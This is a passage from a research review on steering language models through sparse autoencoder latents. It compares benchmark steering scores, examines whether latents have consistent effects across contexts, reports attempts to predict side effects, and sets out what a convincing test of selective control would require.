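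The table gives scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Difference in means steers with the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. ReFT-r1 learns a direction for each concept from examples, and LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, and the others from *AxBench*.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
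|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original *AxBench* results, latents did worse than every other method in the table. Arad and colleagues report that choosing latents by output score improves steering by a factor of two to three, but this compares their selected latents with the *AxBench* scores. Compared with their own run without selection, the gain is about 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. They suggest that the two runs without selection differ because of different instructions or unstable ratings.

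Arad and colleagues also dropped the concepts whose latents scored too low, while the other methods had to handle every concept. Selection helps a researcher avoid latents that don't work, but it doesn't provide working latents for the dropped concepts, and prompting still works far better.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that autoencoder latents can perform almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark when researchers use supervision to select and label them. This result weakens the case against autoencoders, but the supervision removes some of their appeal, which was that they need no labelled examples.

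Better labels do not ensure better steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and compared their automatic labelling scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, which means that in a random pair of these autoencoders, the one with the higher labelling score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was clearest in the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared when several hundred latents were active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, found signs that high sparsity may not be crucial for successful steering.

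Wang and colleagues also propose selecting latents by how much each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They claim an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the average scores they report for the three models imply improvements of 13% to 41%.

They found almost no correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and how much selection improved its steering (−0.07). They take this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective latents. But the correlation uses each autoencoder's gain, not its final steering score, so an interpretable autoencoder that started with a high score and gained little could still steer best.

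None of these scores measures selectivity. A reply can contain the right concept, read well and follow the instruction even if steering has also made it more negative or less accurate.

### Does a latent have the same effect in every context?

A steering vector is most useful if it does the same thing in every context. Hoang and colleagues tested this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the same latent in many contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If the latent has one consistent effect, these changes should point in roughly the same direction.

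The researchers studied latents associated with facts about countries separately from latents that help the model follow a pattern in the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Across three autoencoder designs, 10,632 country latents fired in enough contexts to analyse. Only 25 had a single consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the design, had effects that varied within a few dimensions or showed some weaker structure. Most of the rest had no simple pattern.

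The pattern-following latents were even less consistent, with a single direction in only 3 of 239 cases, but they could still be important. In one task, where the model had to output the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words, removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A latent that helps with copying can do the same job every time, but it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

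Steering may be more predictable than the scarcity of single directions suggests. A consistent change in meaning can favour different tokens, since more formal writing calls for "therefore" in one sentence and "purchase" in another. Hoang and colleagues also removed latents at their natural strength instead of amplifying them, and strong amplification might produce more uniform effects. Even so, a researcher who has seen a latent work on a few prompts has little reason to expect the same change in next-token predictions on new ones.

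### Predicting side effects before steering

Steering every latent in a large dictionary across many texts takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which latents are likely to change other behaviour. Duan tried to predict this for 300 latents in each of four models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B). The predictions used properties measurable without steering, such as how close a latent's direction is to others, which latents fire with it and how strongly its direction would directly affect the output.

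Duan measured two kinds of side effect. Stability is how closely the effects on the output agree in direction across contexts. Collateral spread is based on how many latents in a later layer change by more than a small threshold. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of changed latents was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. These predictions were much better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a latent fires, but they left most of the variation unexplained.

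The best single predictor differed between GPT-2 and Llama, so a rule learned on one model may fail on another. In GPT-2, latents with many close neighbours affected more later latents, as we would expect from the overlap explanation. In Llama, a latent's direct effect on the output was a better predictor.

Duan then ranked new latents by how cleanly they should steer and compared the best and worst groups on new text. In the table, collateral spread is the number of changed latents divided by the size of the effect on the output, so lower is better.

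| Model | Stability, best group | Stability, worst group | Collateral spread, best group | Collateral spread, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In GPT-2, the best group had better stability and less collateral spread, though the evidence for collateral spread was weaker. In Pythia, only the difference in stability was clear. In Llama, collateral spread was 26% lower in the best group but stability hardly differed, and in Gemma the only reliable benefit was a 4% reduction in collateral spread. With a dictionary four times as large for Llama, predictions were still better than the simple baselines, but the benefit of choosing latents this way became less reliable.

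These results come mostly from weak steering, with one unit added along the latent's direction. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread shrank, so the ranking may not hold for the much stronger steering that visibly changes a model's writing. Collateral spread also includes some changes a researcher would want. For example, if steering towards France activates another France latent four layers later, that latent counts as collateral.

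A latent's properties can therefore suggest that steering it is likely to affect many others. But nobody has shown that these properties can identify in advance which behaviour will change, so researchers still have to steer the model to find out.

### What would justify a claim of selective control?

A convincing test would begin with a list of behaviours that should stay the same, written before anyone steers the model. The list should include behaviours involving concepts closely linked to the target, since these are the most likely to change, as well as general abilities such as answering factual questions. Researchers should also decide in advance which linked changes they would accept, such as the appearance of euros in a story set in France.

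They would then choose the latent and its strength on one set of prompts and measure all the effects on another, using the text the model writes. Averages alone could hide serious side effects. If steering makes half the replies much more negative and the other half more positive by the same amount, the average sentiment doesn't change.

The test also needs to compare steering the feature with steering along a random direction of the same length, to show how much of the disturbance any push of that size would cause. Comparisons with prompting and difference in means show whether the autoencoder adds anything. The methods should be compared at strengths that produce the same intended effect, because a weak intervention nearly always seems to have fewer side effects than a strong one. Existing benchmarks are not a good substitute, since Chanin found that SAEBench's main test of whether removing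 one concept affects others is too unreliable to use.

Even a good result supports conclusions only about the model, layer, steering strength and behaviours tested. If researchers pick 50 concepts at random from a large collection and steering changes none of them, they can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 6% of the collection. Mueller and colleagues' experiment used only four concepts, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence about other concepts.
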